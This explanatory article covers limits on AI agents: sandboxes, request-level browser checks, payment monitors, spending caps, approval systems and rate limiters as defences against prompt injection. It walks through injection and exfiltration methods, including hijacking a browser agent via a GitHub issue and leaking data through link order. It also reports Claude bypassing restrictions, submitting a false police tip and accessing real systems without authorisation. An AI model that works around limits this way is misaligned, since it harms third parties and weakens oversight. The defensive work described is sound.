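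The assistant has to connect to the firm's mail server, which will deliver a message to any address. Even if the firm blocked every other connection, an attacker could have the assistant email a contract to a stranger. That message and a reply to a customer both go to the same server, so the proxy can't distinguish them by destination. Uchibeke, whose company develops software for checking tool calls, points out that sandboxes in general don't enforce rules about who may receive a message.

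### A theft the user asked for

In the other failure, a phishing exercise in February 2026, an employee ran a researcher's prompt and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that prompt could be from about 80% to nearly 100%.

Defences in the model look for actions that don't fit what the user wants, but here the user had typed the request. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them too. A filter that searched outgoing traffic for credentials might also have failed, because the prompt included instructions for Claude to encode them first.

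Limits on files and network connections work even if nobody recognises the attack. If the sandbox had hidden the credentials file, Claude would have had nothing to send, and if the proxy had refused connections to unknown servers, the data would have stayed on the computer. The Cowork case is a reason to use both limits, because an attacker who expects an allowlist can ask the agent to send the data to an approved service, and then only the file limit would help.

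When staff shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Those agents could now read the prompt, so Anthropic added a distinctive string to the thread to detect whether any of them had picked it up.

### Checking a browser's requests instead of its clicks

Some agents use a web browser as a person would, by looking at the page, clicking and typing. A domain allowlist is too coarse for them because reading a message and deleting it can happen on the same site. Rules about clicks don't work well either. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a click at one position on the screen can do different things depending on the site, its current state and the screen resolution.

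They illustrate the problem with a real attack on OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent. The user asked it to investigate an issue on GitHub, where anyone can post. The issue told the agent to find the user's private email address on Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and send it to the attacker's site. Stopping the agent from navigating to Hacker News might not prevent this. When Meng and colleagues tried this restriction on another browser agent, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

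Their alternative is to check the requests that the browser sends to a website. However an agent reaches a button, pressing it has to produce a request before anything changes on the site, and a request has a definite meaning. On the programming site GitLab, for example, a request of one particular form adds a new access key to the user's account. ceLLMate works in three stages:

1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the requests the site accepts and the action each one performs. They or another trusted party also write rules with adjustable values, such as a maximum price for an order.
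2. When the user describes a task, a language model selects the rules that fit and fills in the values. If the user wants to spend at most $50 on Amazon, the rule for checkout gets a limit of $50.
3. A browser extension intercepts each request and blocks those that the rules don't permit.

Checking at this point also helps when a page changes between the agent's decision and its click, because the extension inspects the request that the click produces, regardless of what the agent meant to click. Rashidi cites research that found ten open-source browser agents vulnerable to such changes.

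In tests, ceLLMate blocked all 12 simulated attacks and made browsing 7.25% to 15% slower. Because there were only 12 attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%. The language models chose and filled in the rules correctly more than 94% of the time, so some tasks run under rules that are too loose or too strict.

Even with the correct rules, ceLLMate doesn't track whether hostile text influenced a request. If the task is to comment on a GitHub issue, an attacker may be able to dictate the comment and make it include any private information the agent has seen. The system also depends on websites publishing sitemaps. Meng and colleagues expect websites to do so because many sites already publish similar files for search engines and browsers.

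Choosing permissions is harder still when a conversation has several tasks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue and then to summarize it. The second task needs different permissions. If the system clears the agent's memory before choosing them, the agent loses useful context, but otherwise hostile text from the first task might influence the choice. ceLLMate currently handles only single tasks.

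### Limits on how much can leave

An operator can also cap how much data leaves each hour. Suppose the firm's assistant can read 20 GB of documents, and the firm might take 60 hours to notice a theft that starts on a Friday evening. To lose no more than 1 GB in that time, the firm has to limit outgoing data to about 17 MB an hour. At that rate, a thief would need 50 days to take all 20 GB.

The same limit gives very different protection depending on the size of what the attacker wants.

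| What the attacker takes | Size | Time at 17 MB an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 16-character password | 16 bytes | a few thousandths of a second |
| One contract | 100 KB | about 22 seconds |
| All the firm's documents | 20 GB | 50 days |
| The weights of a large AI model | 1 TB | nearly 7 years |

Limits on outgoing traffic are particularly well suited to protecting model weights, the numbers produced by training a model. The weights are very large, and a thief who has only a tenth of them can't run the model. Anthropic introduced such limits to protect its weights in 2025, around the launch of Claude Opus 4.

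The firm's documents are different because leaking even one can do harm. The 1 GB that the firm was prepared to lose is 10,000 contracts, and an attacker would take the most valuable first. A hijacked agent could also read the contracts and send only the clients' names and the prices. At 100 bytes per contract, it could send these details for 1,000 contracts in 22 seconds.

A volume limit does almost nothing to protect a password. To make a 16-character password take 60 hours to leak, the firm would have to limit the assistant to one character every 3 hours and 45 minutes, which is too slow to send even a single reply.

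Limits on the number of requests have the same problem. A sample policy in Uchibeke's paper combines a list of allowed domains with a maximum of 60 calls a minute. If each call could carry 2,000 characters, an agent could still send out 7.2 MB an hour, and a single call would be enough to leak a password.

An attack on Claude's chat service shows how little an attacker may need. The service keeps a summary of the user's past conversations, can search those conversations, and has a tool for reading web pages. Reading a page can leak data because the agent might put a secret in the address it requests. Willison explains that Anthropic tried to prevent this by letting the tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. An attacker therefore couldn't have Claude add the user's private details to the end of an address and open it.

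In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) used a loophole he found to extract his own name, employer and home town from a conversation that looked normal. The three facts came to 27 characters, so no practical limit on the volume of data sent would have blocked them.

An agent that can't write its own addresses can still send information by choosing among fixed ones. Suppose a tool may follow links on a page it has opened, and an attacker's page has 26 links, one for each letter. The agent can spell out a word by the order in which it opens them, sending about 4.7 bits with each link it opens.

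For short secrets, it makes more sense to control which details the agent may send, or to keep the secrets away from it. Only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's review is mainly about controlling outgoing traffic. Its system limits each outgoing message to the details the task requires, so an agent booking a hotel might send the dates of a trip without the rest of the calendar. In hundreds of simulated attacks, the system substantially reduced how often they succeeded without making the agents worse at their tasks.

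### Agents with access to the open internet

Network limits also matter when nobody is attacking the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described four kinds of behaviour that the company found in its own tests and daily work. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its page-fetching tool.

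Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

A proxy should check where a connection ends up as well as the first address, because a short link can begin at a permitted domain and redirect to a forbidden one.

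In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. An allowlist of test sites would have prevented the submission, and so would a rule that let the model read pages but not submit forms.

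In four earlier and more serious incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because it hadn't realised that another set of tests also had internet access. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

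Operators shouldn't treat a sandbox's settings or the model's instructions as proof that the sandbox is offline. They can check by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside it before each deployment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live check that Anthropic has added. When a model unexpectedly gets internet access or aggressively probes its test environment, a classifier is meant to block the tool call, end the task and alert a person.

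The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its tests to the internet. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

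*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has gone further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Testers can often replace real websites with simulated ones, but the firm's assistant has to exchange email with real customers.

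## Limits on actions: permissions, spending caps and approvals

A sandbox would let the forged $1,900 invoice through. To stop the payment, the reference monitor, which checks each tool call, has to examine the recipient, the amount, the source of the account number and the payments already made that day.

### How a monitor checks one payment

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport is a public specification for such a monitor. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. If the assistant asks to pay $1,900, the check goes roughly like this:

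1. The software that runs the agent pauses before the payment and sends the monitor the tool's name and arguments.
2. The monitor checks that the passport is active and that payments are on its list of permitted actions.
3. It looks up the policy for payments. If it can't find one, it refuses the call.
4. It compares the arguments with the policy's rules, such as a maximum amount and a list of recipients. One broken rule is enough for a refusal.
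5. If nothing is wrong, it allows the payment. Whatever the decision, it adds a signed entry to a log.

These steps don't use a language model, so an email that fools the assistant doesn't affect the decision. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds in tests, while a typical tool call takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds.

These steps cover the tool and its arguments but not where the arguments came from, so they can miss a fraudster who copies a real supplier's invoice and changes only the bank account. The monitor in *APEX* (2026) also checks the source of each argument. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the permitted source of each argument. The firm's contract might allow the amount to come from the invoice but require the account number to come from the firm's own supplier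 list.

When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor traces each argument back through its records of earlier tool calls and blocks the payment unless it can reproduce those values from permitted sources. This check catches a changed account number but misses an inflated amount, because the contract allows the amount to come from the invoice.

The system also replaces parts of the outside text with random codes before the agent reads it. If a code appears in a proposed action, the monitor refuses the action, because the agent must have used text that the task gave it no reason to use.

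### A strict policy under attack

Uchibeke's company, APort, runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking assistant into unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed any recipient and large amounts, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. On the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, despite a $5,000 prize. In several sessions, contestants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the monitor still blocked it.

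The fall from 74.6% to 0% is weaker evidence than it looks that these limits would protect a working assistant. The passport on the hardest level granted no capabilities and set a limit of $0, so a contestant could win only by getting round the monitor. Nobody did, but a firm that pays real invoices needs a looser policy, and the comparison didn't measure how often attacks succeed against one. It also wasn't a controlled experiment. Contestants chose which levels to attempt, and they favoured persuasion over technical attacks on the software. Uchibeke has a commercial interest in the result.

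### Granting only what the task needs

Security engineers choose a looser policy by the principle of least privilege, under which a program has only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. The firm's assistant needs to read invoices, reply to the people who wrote, and pay suppliers, but not to forward old emails, delete anything or add a new supplier. If a person adds each new supplier after a phone call, a stranger can't get money sent to a new account, however convincing the invoice. An attacker could still trigger payments to real suppliers, but the firm would have a good chance of getting that money back.

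Permissions tend to outlast the work they were meant for. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that issues a permission for one part of a task and cancels it as soon as that part ends. Many users instead grant broad permissions to save time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules letting shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover programs that can run any code the model writes. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

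Some users try to make broad access safe by listing forbidden commands. The study mentioned earlier, *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), found most such denylists fragile. It covered seven kinds of file operation, including reading, copying and deleting, and counted a denylist as fragile for an operation if the list blocked some but not all of the commands that perform it. One project, for example, blocked six common ways of displaying a file of secrets, but programs meant for copying or comparing files can display it too.

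Chen and Lin had to infer what each list was meant to block. They assumed that anyone who blocks one way of doing something wants to block every way, but some developers may have left a versatile command available because they needed it. The share of lists that block less than their developers intended could therefore be lower. An attacker can use a command left available whether or not the developer meant to allow it. Blocking an operation completely would take 217 more commands on average, which isn't practical by hand. Even a list built into Claude Code, meant to send risky programs for review, missed a standard text-processing tool that can start other programs.

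### Adding up small payments

A limit on each call fails if the attacker can make many calls. If the firm's $2,000 limit applied to each payment instead of each email, one hostile email could trigger 50 payments that each pass the check and together empty the account.

A sample Open Agent Passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but Uchibeke acknowledges that version 1.0 evaluates each call on its own, so it can't catch several small transfers that together exceed a limit. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

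With a running total, the rule is simple. Let *S* be the amount the assistant has paid or committed to pay in the past 24 hours, *a* the proposed payment, *m* the limit per payment and *C* the cap on the total. The monitor allows the payment only if

*a* ≤ *m* and *S* + *a* ≤ *C*.

With *m* = $200 and *C* = $500, two payments of $200 pass and a third fails because it would bring the total to $600. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a test of the same idea, in which a model splits a transfer into two payments of 300. The software adds up the payments and blocks the one that exceeds the quota.

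*Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up an agent's bills, describes a cost limit that stops all later calls once spending has crossed a threshold but can't undo the call that crossed it. A payment limit built that way would let an assistant that had spent $499 pay another $200. The firm can avoid this by checking the limit before each payment, because it knows the amount in advance, whereas the cost of a model's response depends on how long it turns out to be.

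The monitor must also handle calls one at a time. If the assistant requests five payments at once and the monitor compares each with the same starting total, all five could pass even if together they exceed the cap. If a $500 daily cap resets at midnight, an attacker could take $500 just before midnight and $500 just after. Counting spending over the past 24 hours prevents this, although an attack that ran unnoticed for a 60-hour weekend could still take $1,500.

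The firm could also cap totals other than spending, such as the number of new recipients its assistant writes to in a day or the number of old emails it opens. In the RATION experiments described earlier, such caps stopped attacks that limits on single actions had missed.

But a cap can also block legitimate payments. An unrelated payment system, also called *APEX* (2026), applied a daily cap to agents that buy access to online services. The system refused any request that would have exceeded the budget, so total spending fell by 27.3% and only 52.8% of requests went through. At the firm, an attacker who used up the $500 early in the day would also stop the assistant from paying genuine suppliers until the next day.

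### Withdrawing tools before the agent reads a stranger's text

A monitor can also change an agent's permissions partway through a task. For example, an email assistant can safely hold some tools until it opens its first outside email, because no stranger has had a chance to influence it before then. It should lose those tools afterwards. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that under certain conditions, withdrawing tools at that moment is enough to prevent leaks.

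The proof covers agents that follow a fixed plan. A trusted planner writes the steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. A language model then helps with steps such as summarising an email. In the basic case, a successful injection makes the model insert one extra tool call between the planned steps.

A strict definition of security would require that outsiders learn nothing about the user's data, but useful agents often reveal some of it on purpose. For example, a user might tell an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Dongol therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if any two possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart using an injection could also be told apart by sending some email to the imaginary agent.

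By this standard, an injection causes a leak if it makes the assistant include a password-reset code, which the imaginary agent would never send to anyone. Sending the calendar doesn't count, since the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting.

The main theorem concerns a monitor that withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. Any plan run under such a monitor is relatively secure. The argument has three parts:

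- Before the first untrusted read, there is no hostile text to obey, so the real and imaginary agents behave identically.
- After it, the monitor refuses every injected call, and the attacker sees nothing.
- The monitor treats the planned steps the same way for both agents, so both send the same messages in the same order.

Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified this theorem and results for 25 example agents. Some of the examples concern timing. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret before it gives up the tool. If the agent gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the injection can still make it send anything it already had in memory.

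Restoring a removed tool is also risky. In another example, the user's next request restores the sending tool while a hostile email is still in the model's context, and the model obeys the email. The monitor should restore tools only in a new session that retains nothing from earlier untrusted text. The firm could start a new session for each of its 100 daily emails.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Every tool call and every untrusted read must go through the monitor. The model may obey hostile text at any step, but its timing must not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. Tools must not return replies that an attacker writes in response to a call, which rules out a search engine the attacker runs. The attacker may see the contents and order of messages, but not their exact timing or any refusals. The condition on refusals is easy to break by accident. For example,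 the Open Agent Passport gives the agent a reason for each refusal so that it can explain the problem to the user. If the agent repeated that reason in a reply to a stranger, it would reveal the firm's rules.

The theorem covers only leaks. It doesn't address injections that cause harm without revealing anything, such as a payment to the wrong account, although withdrawing the payment tool prevents that. It also excludes the ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks each action after seeing the last result, because the comparison with an imaginary agent requires a fixed plan.

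Relative security also doesn't require the agent to be useful. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure. The firm's assistant would lose its payment and email tools as soon as it opened the day's first message. It could still sort the mail and summarise it for the owner, but it couldn't pay an invoice it had just read.

### One permitted message and two possible senders

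Capping the number of messages seems less drastic than withdrawing the tool. Two of Dongol's examples cap each run at one sent message, but have opposite results.

In Budget Race, the agent reads an email and then sends its planned reply containing the calendar. A hostile email can make the model send the reset code to the attacker before that reply. Sending the code uses up the allowance, so the monitor blocks the planned reply. In Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads any untrusted text. This uses up the allowance before the hostile email arrives, so every injected message fails.

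The cap in Budget Race still reduces *D* by limiting how many messages an attacker can send, but it doesn't protect a secret that fits in one message. To prevent a leak altogether, an operator has to use up the allowance before the agent reads anything from outside. This works only for messages whose contents don't depend on the email, so the agent could send a daily report to the owner but not a reply to a customer.

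An approval can permit any single action of a given type. If the user approves "send an email", an injected instruction can use up that approval before the agent sends the planned email. Approving a specific message to a specific recipient allows only that message to go out. Approving exact calls lets the agent act after reading untrusted text, but the protection depends on the user reading what they approve.

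### People who approve almost everything

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

In a more direct test of approvals, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own computers, but that wouldn't explain why refusals were rarer later in the session.

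Asking for approval less often may help, because users seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The owner of the firm would probably do better checking two new suppliers a day than clicking through every payment.

### A second model as the approver

By default on most plans, Claude Code now uses a second model to review actions instead of asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the review. For the rest, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and the model reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the text the agent has read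 or the agent's own explanations, so hostile text can't reach it directly and the agent can't persuade it. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

The reviewer missed about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised without any attacker involved. This figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls.

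An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), found much worse results. It gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old files without saying exactly which. Across the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. More than a third of the actions never reached the reviewer, partly because it doesn't check file edits inside the project. Ambiguous tasks are harder to judge, for people as well as models, so these rates shouldn't be applied to everyday work. They suggest the reviewer is least reliable when the user's instructions are vague.

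Anthropic tested a later version of the reviewer on the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers, and it blocked 89%. Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. The reviewer accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without it. OpenAI's equivalent made a larger difference in the same test, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with an automatic reviewer.

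An approver lowers *p* in the firm's formula. If a person caught 13.6% of hostile payments, the expected-loss cap at *p* = 0.5% would rise from 50 emails a day to 57, and a reviewer that caught 89% would raise it to 454. The firm shouldn't count on the 89% rate, because it comes from obviously dangerous shell commands, whereas a forged invoice looks like ordinary business. A reviewer that never sees the email also can't notice anything odd about the invoice, and paying it fits the owner's instruction to pay what is due.

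### Combining defences

Multiplying the miss rates of real defences doesn't reliably predict how many attacks will get past all of them. That calculation assumes their misses are independent, in which case four defences that each missed 10% of attacks would together let through only one in 10,000. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences alone and in combinations of up to four in *Defense Composer*, mostly on the AgentDojo benchmark.

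| Defences | Normal tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | not comparable |
| Two: marking outside text, restricting tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Four: marking outside text, two kinds of cleaning, checking each call | 5.0% | 0% | 8.0% |

The four defences together stopped every fixed attack, but largely because the agent could do so little that it completed only 2 of 40 normal tasks. Against attacks written for each combination of defences, it did no better than the agent with two defences. Each rate comes from 100 attempts, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

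Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to defences interfering with each other. In a similar combination, one defence marked outside text, including a file's ID number, by adding a string of symbols. The agent passed the altered number to a tool, which reported that the file didn't exist. In another case, a defence reworded the user's request, so the agent posted a message that differed slightly from the one the user had dictated.

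When the four defences also passed on where each piece of cleaned text had come from, the share of completed tasks rose from 5% to 35%, and still no fixed attacks succeeded. An operator who adds a defence should rerun ordinary tasks as well as attacks, since fewer successful attacks may only mean that the agent has stopped working.

### What the limits cost in ordinary work

People who build agents often object that strict limits block useful work. Measured losses range from almost none of the agent's usefulness to most of it. *APEX* compares several defences using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Tool Filter has a model choose the necessary tools before the task starts, Task Shield has a model compare each call with the user's request, and Progent applies permission rules to tools and their arguments. The second benchmark, ASB, gives the agent some tools that the attacker controls.

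| Defence | AgentDojo: normal tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | ASB: normal tasks completed | ASB: attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.7% | 17.0% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| Tool Filter | 21.6% | 0.2% | 47.1% | 15.3% |
| Task Shield | 43.3% | 0.3% | 78.4% | 14.5% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 14.3% |
| *APEX* | 86.6% | 0% | 90.2% | 0% |

The developers of one system ran all these tests, so its lead over the others may not hold up elsewhere. Permission rules lowered Progent's score by about one point on AgentDojo and 35 points on ASB. Tool Filter lost most of the normal tasks here, but the two-defence combination that included it completed 77.5% of them on the same benchmark with a different model. Because results vary this much, operators can't rely on published figures and have to measure a limit's effect on task completion with the model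 and tasks they will use.

How many tasks an agent completes under these limits depends partly on what the system does after refusing a call. When *APEX* refuses a call, it tries to rebuild the call from approved values, or hands the remaining work to a new agent that hasn't read the hostile text. Without this recovery step, the share of ASB tasks completed under attack fell from 85.1% to 62.2%.

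A contract written in advance can't cover a request like "do whatever this email asks", because the user has left the decision to the sender. "Pay what is due" has nearly the same problem. The user could instead name the suppliers and set a monthly maximum for each. The assistant would then pay routine invoices by itself, and a person would handle new suppliers and unusual amounts.

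## Capping the number of messages, requests and tries

The firm can limit how much outside mail its assistant reads, as well as what the assistant may do. It has calculated a cap of 50 emails a day, but it still has to decide when a day begins, whether to count all senders together, and what to do with emails over the cap.

### Three ways to count

A rate limiter is software that enforces a cap like this. It can count emails over a fixed window, such as midnight to midnight, and then restart from zero, or it can use a sliding window and count the emails accepted in the past 24 hours.

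A token bucket gains tokens at a steady refill rate, *r*, up to a maximum, *b*, and each email must use one token to go through. The refill rate limits the long-run average number of emails sent per unit of time. The maximum, known as the burst size, limits how many emails can go through at once after a quiet spell.

Suppose each method allows three emails an hour, and seven emails arrive between 9:50 and 10:52. The fixed window resets at 10:00. The bucket starts full with three tokens and refills continuously at one token every 20 minutes. A person handles any email the limiter holds back.

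| Arrival | Fixed window | Sliding window | Token bucket (tokens available) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:50 | accept | accept | accept (3.00) |
| 9:55 | accept | accept | accept (2.25) |
| 9:58 | accept | accept | accept (1.40) |
| 10:02 | accept | hold | hold (0.60) |
| 10:05 | accept | hold | hold (0.75) |
| 10:20 | accept | hold | accept (1.50) |
| 10:52 | hold | accept | accept (2.10) |

The fixed window lets six emails through in half an hour because its count resets in the middle of the burst. The sliding window accepts at most three in any hour. The token bucket accepts five in total. Over any *t* hours it can accept at most *b* + *r* × *t* emails, so a full bucket of this size could accept six in one hour.

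An operator who bases a cap on potential damage has to account for how the limiter counts. A fixed daily window lets an attacker use two days' allowance around midnight, as with a daily spending cap. A sliding window prevents this. For a cap of 50 in any 24 hours, a token bucket also works if *b* + 24*r* is at most 50, where *b* is the burst size and *r* is the number of tokens added per hour. For example, the bucket could have a burst size of 10 and add a token every 36 minutes.

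A smaller burst size also limits what an attacker can do before anybody reacts. If a rehearsed attack works half the time, a burst of 10 emails would cost the firm $10,000 on average, and a burst of 50 would cost $50,000.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas. The short-term limits include a cap on concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once. If the firm's assistant handled one email at a time, switching it off would leave at most one payment half-finished.

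The limiter can refuse the excess, hand it to a person or put it in a queue. A queue helps only with bursts. If 100 emails arrive each day and the assistant may read only 50, the queue grows by 50 a day.

### Whose messages to count together

*Input threats*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends a separate limit for each user, account or session. Where identities are unreliable, it suggests setting limits by internet address or device characteristics instead. It also recommends a total cap, in case attackers spread their requests over many identities.

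| Where the cap sits | What it limits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each sender or account | tries by one identity | attackers can create more identities |
| Each source, such as a network or email domain | tries from one place | attackers can switch networks, and honest users may share one |
| Each task | outside items read during one job | an attacker may be able to start more tasks |
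| The whole system | all tries, whoever makes them | anyone can use up the allowance |

Only the whole-system cap matches *N* in the firm's formulas. If the firm allowed five emails per sender with no overall cap, an attacker with 1,000 addresses could send 5,000. At *p* = 0.5%, those emails would cost the firm $50,000 on average.

Even with a cap on the number of items the model reads per task, the total grows with the number of tasks. Linked pages can carry hostile text too, so the firm needs to count every item the model reads toward its daily cap, or divide that cap by the number of items allowed per task to get the number of tasks allowed per day.

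### Step limits and automatic shut-off

A step limit restricts how many rounds of the agent loop one task can use. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Security* that they added limits to their agent, which tests computer systems for weaknesses, because a scan that normally finished within an hour once ran for six. The scan overran because one of the agent's tools had no stopping condition.

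Software outside the model now limits the time for each tool call, the total tool time in a session and the number of turns an agent can take. Each limit prevents something the others allow. For example, 20 calls that each stay within a 30-minute limit can still add up to ten hours.

Step limits contain runaway tasks, but they may do little against prompt injection. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, which describes LangGraph's loop limit, tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks. Each task was designed to need three tool calls, and one of the tool results contained a hidden hostile instruction.

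| Turn limit | Hostile text in first result | In second result | In third result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 65% | 20% | 10% |

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, the turn limit made almost no difference to the success rate. A diagram in the paper gives 10% instead of 60% for the three-turn limit, which contradicts the detailed results and the text.

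In one successful attack, the agent needed only two calls, one to read an email thread and one to email the attacker. A one-call limit would have stopped the attack, but also most useful work. The experiment didn't test limits below three calls, the number some tasks required, or tasks long enough for an attacker to need many steps.

The position of the hostile text mattered more, largely because the agent often finished before reaching it. With a five-turn limit, the agent called enough tools to reach the first result in 18 of 20 tasks, but the second in only 7. This somewhat supports limiting how many outside items an agent reads rather than how many steps it takes. However, each rate comes from only 20 trials on an old model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the hostile text in the same tasks, partly because it often answered without using a tool.

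An automatic shut-off can stop an attacker sooner than a fixed cap because it responds to failed attempts. Suppose each hostile email has a 0.5% chance of success and a separate 5% chance of triggering a shut-off, perhaps because it makes the assistant request a forbidden payment. The other emails do nothing. If *q* is the chance of triggering the shut-off, the chance that the attacker succeeds first is

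*p* / (*p* + *q*) = 0.5 / 5.5 ≈ 9%.

If the firm waits for three alarms before shutting down, the chance of at least one success rises to 25%. Waiting reduces interruptions from false alarms but gives the attacker more tries. If the attacker has tested a text beforehand and it works half the time, the chance of success before the first alarm is 91%.

OWASP advises building the shut-off into the surrounding infrastructure, for example by revoking credentials, so that it works even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

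### What today's limits are for

Many existing limits protect computing capacity and budgets. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, says its limits on AI endpoints let customers "manage capacity and costs". Customers can cap requests or tokens per minute for a whole service and for individual users. For services that give models access to tools, they can cap requests but not tokens.

Some companies publish fixed allowances. Secureworks, a security company, limits each customer organisation and each user within it. These limits apply over a sliding 24-hour window.

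| Secureworks feature | Organisation's daily limit | User's daily limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis of computer commands | 250 | 50 |
| Search of security data | 100 | 20 |
| Case summary | 50 | 10 |

The limits differ between features, possibly because some need more computing power. None of these features pays invoices, but a request to one that did would count the same toward such a quota as a request to one that only writes summaries. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* likewise recommends rate limits and user quotas to prevent excessive resource use.

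Operators of this software can base the limit on damage. A firm using a configurable limiter, for example, could set it to 50 a day.

Noumi and colleagues derive one of their caps from a formula. They assume that most tool calls finish quickly but a few run for a very long time. The best time limit for a call is then

*β* = *α* × *v* / *c*,

where *v* is the value of a completed call and *c* is the cost of running it for a minute. The parameter *α* describes the distribution of running times, with a smaller value meaning more very long runs. A call that has already run for *β* minutes has roughly an *α*/*β* chance of finishing in the next one, so another minute is worth about *αv*/*β*. Beyond the limit, that is less than the minute costs.

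With *α* = 0.5, a completed call worth $60 and a running cost *c* of $1 a minute, the limit is 30 minutes. Noumi and colleagues use that limit for their tool that looks for SQL injection. They include only the running cost in *c*, but an operator could make this a damage-based cap by adding the expected harm per minute.

Other limits are meant to slow attackers who need many requests, for example to copy a model by collecting its answers or to find an input that works. OWASP advises operators to set thresholds from normal use or expected workload, then estimate how long an attack would take. At one interaction a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 takes about 167 hours, which may give someone time to notice it.

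This calculation includes the number of tries and the time needed, but not the damage a successful try would do. OWASP recommends tighter limits for agents that read untrusted content. It also tells operators to balance usability against the risk they can accept, but doesn't explain how to turn that risk into a number of messages.

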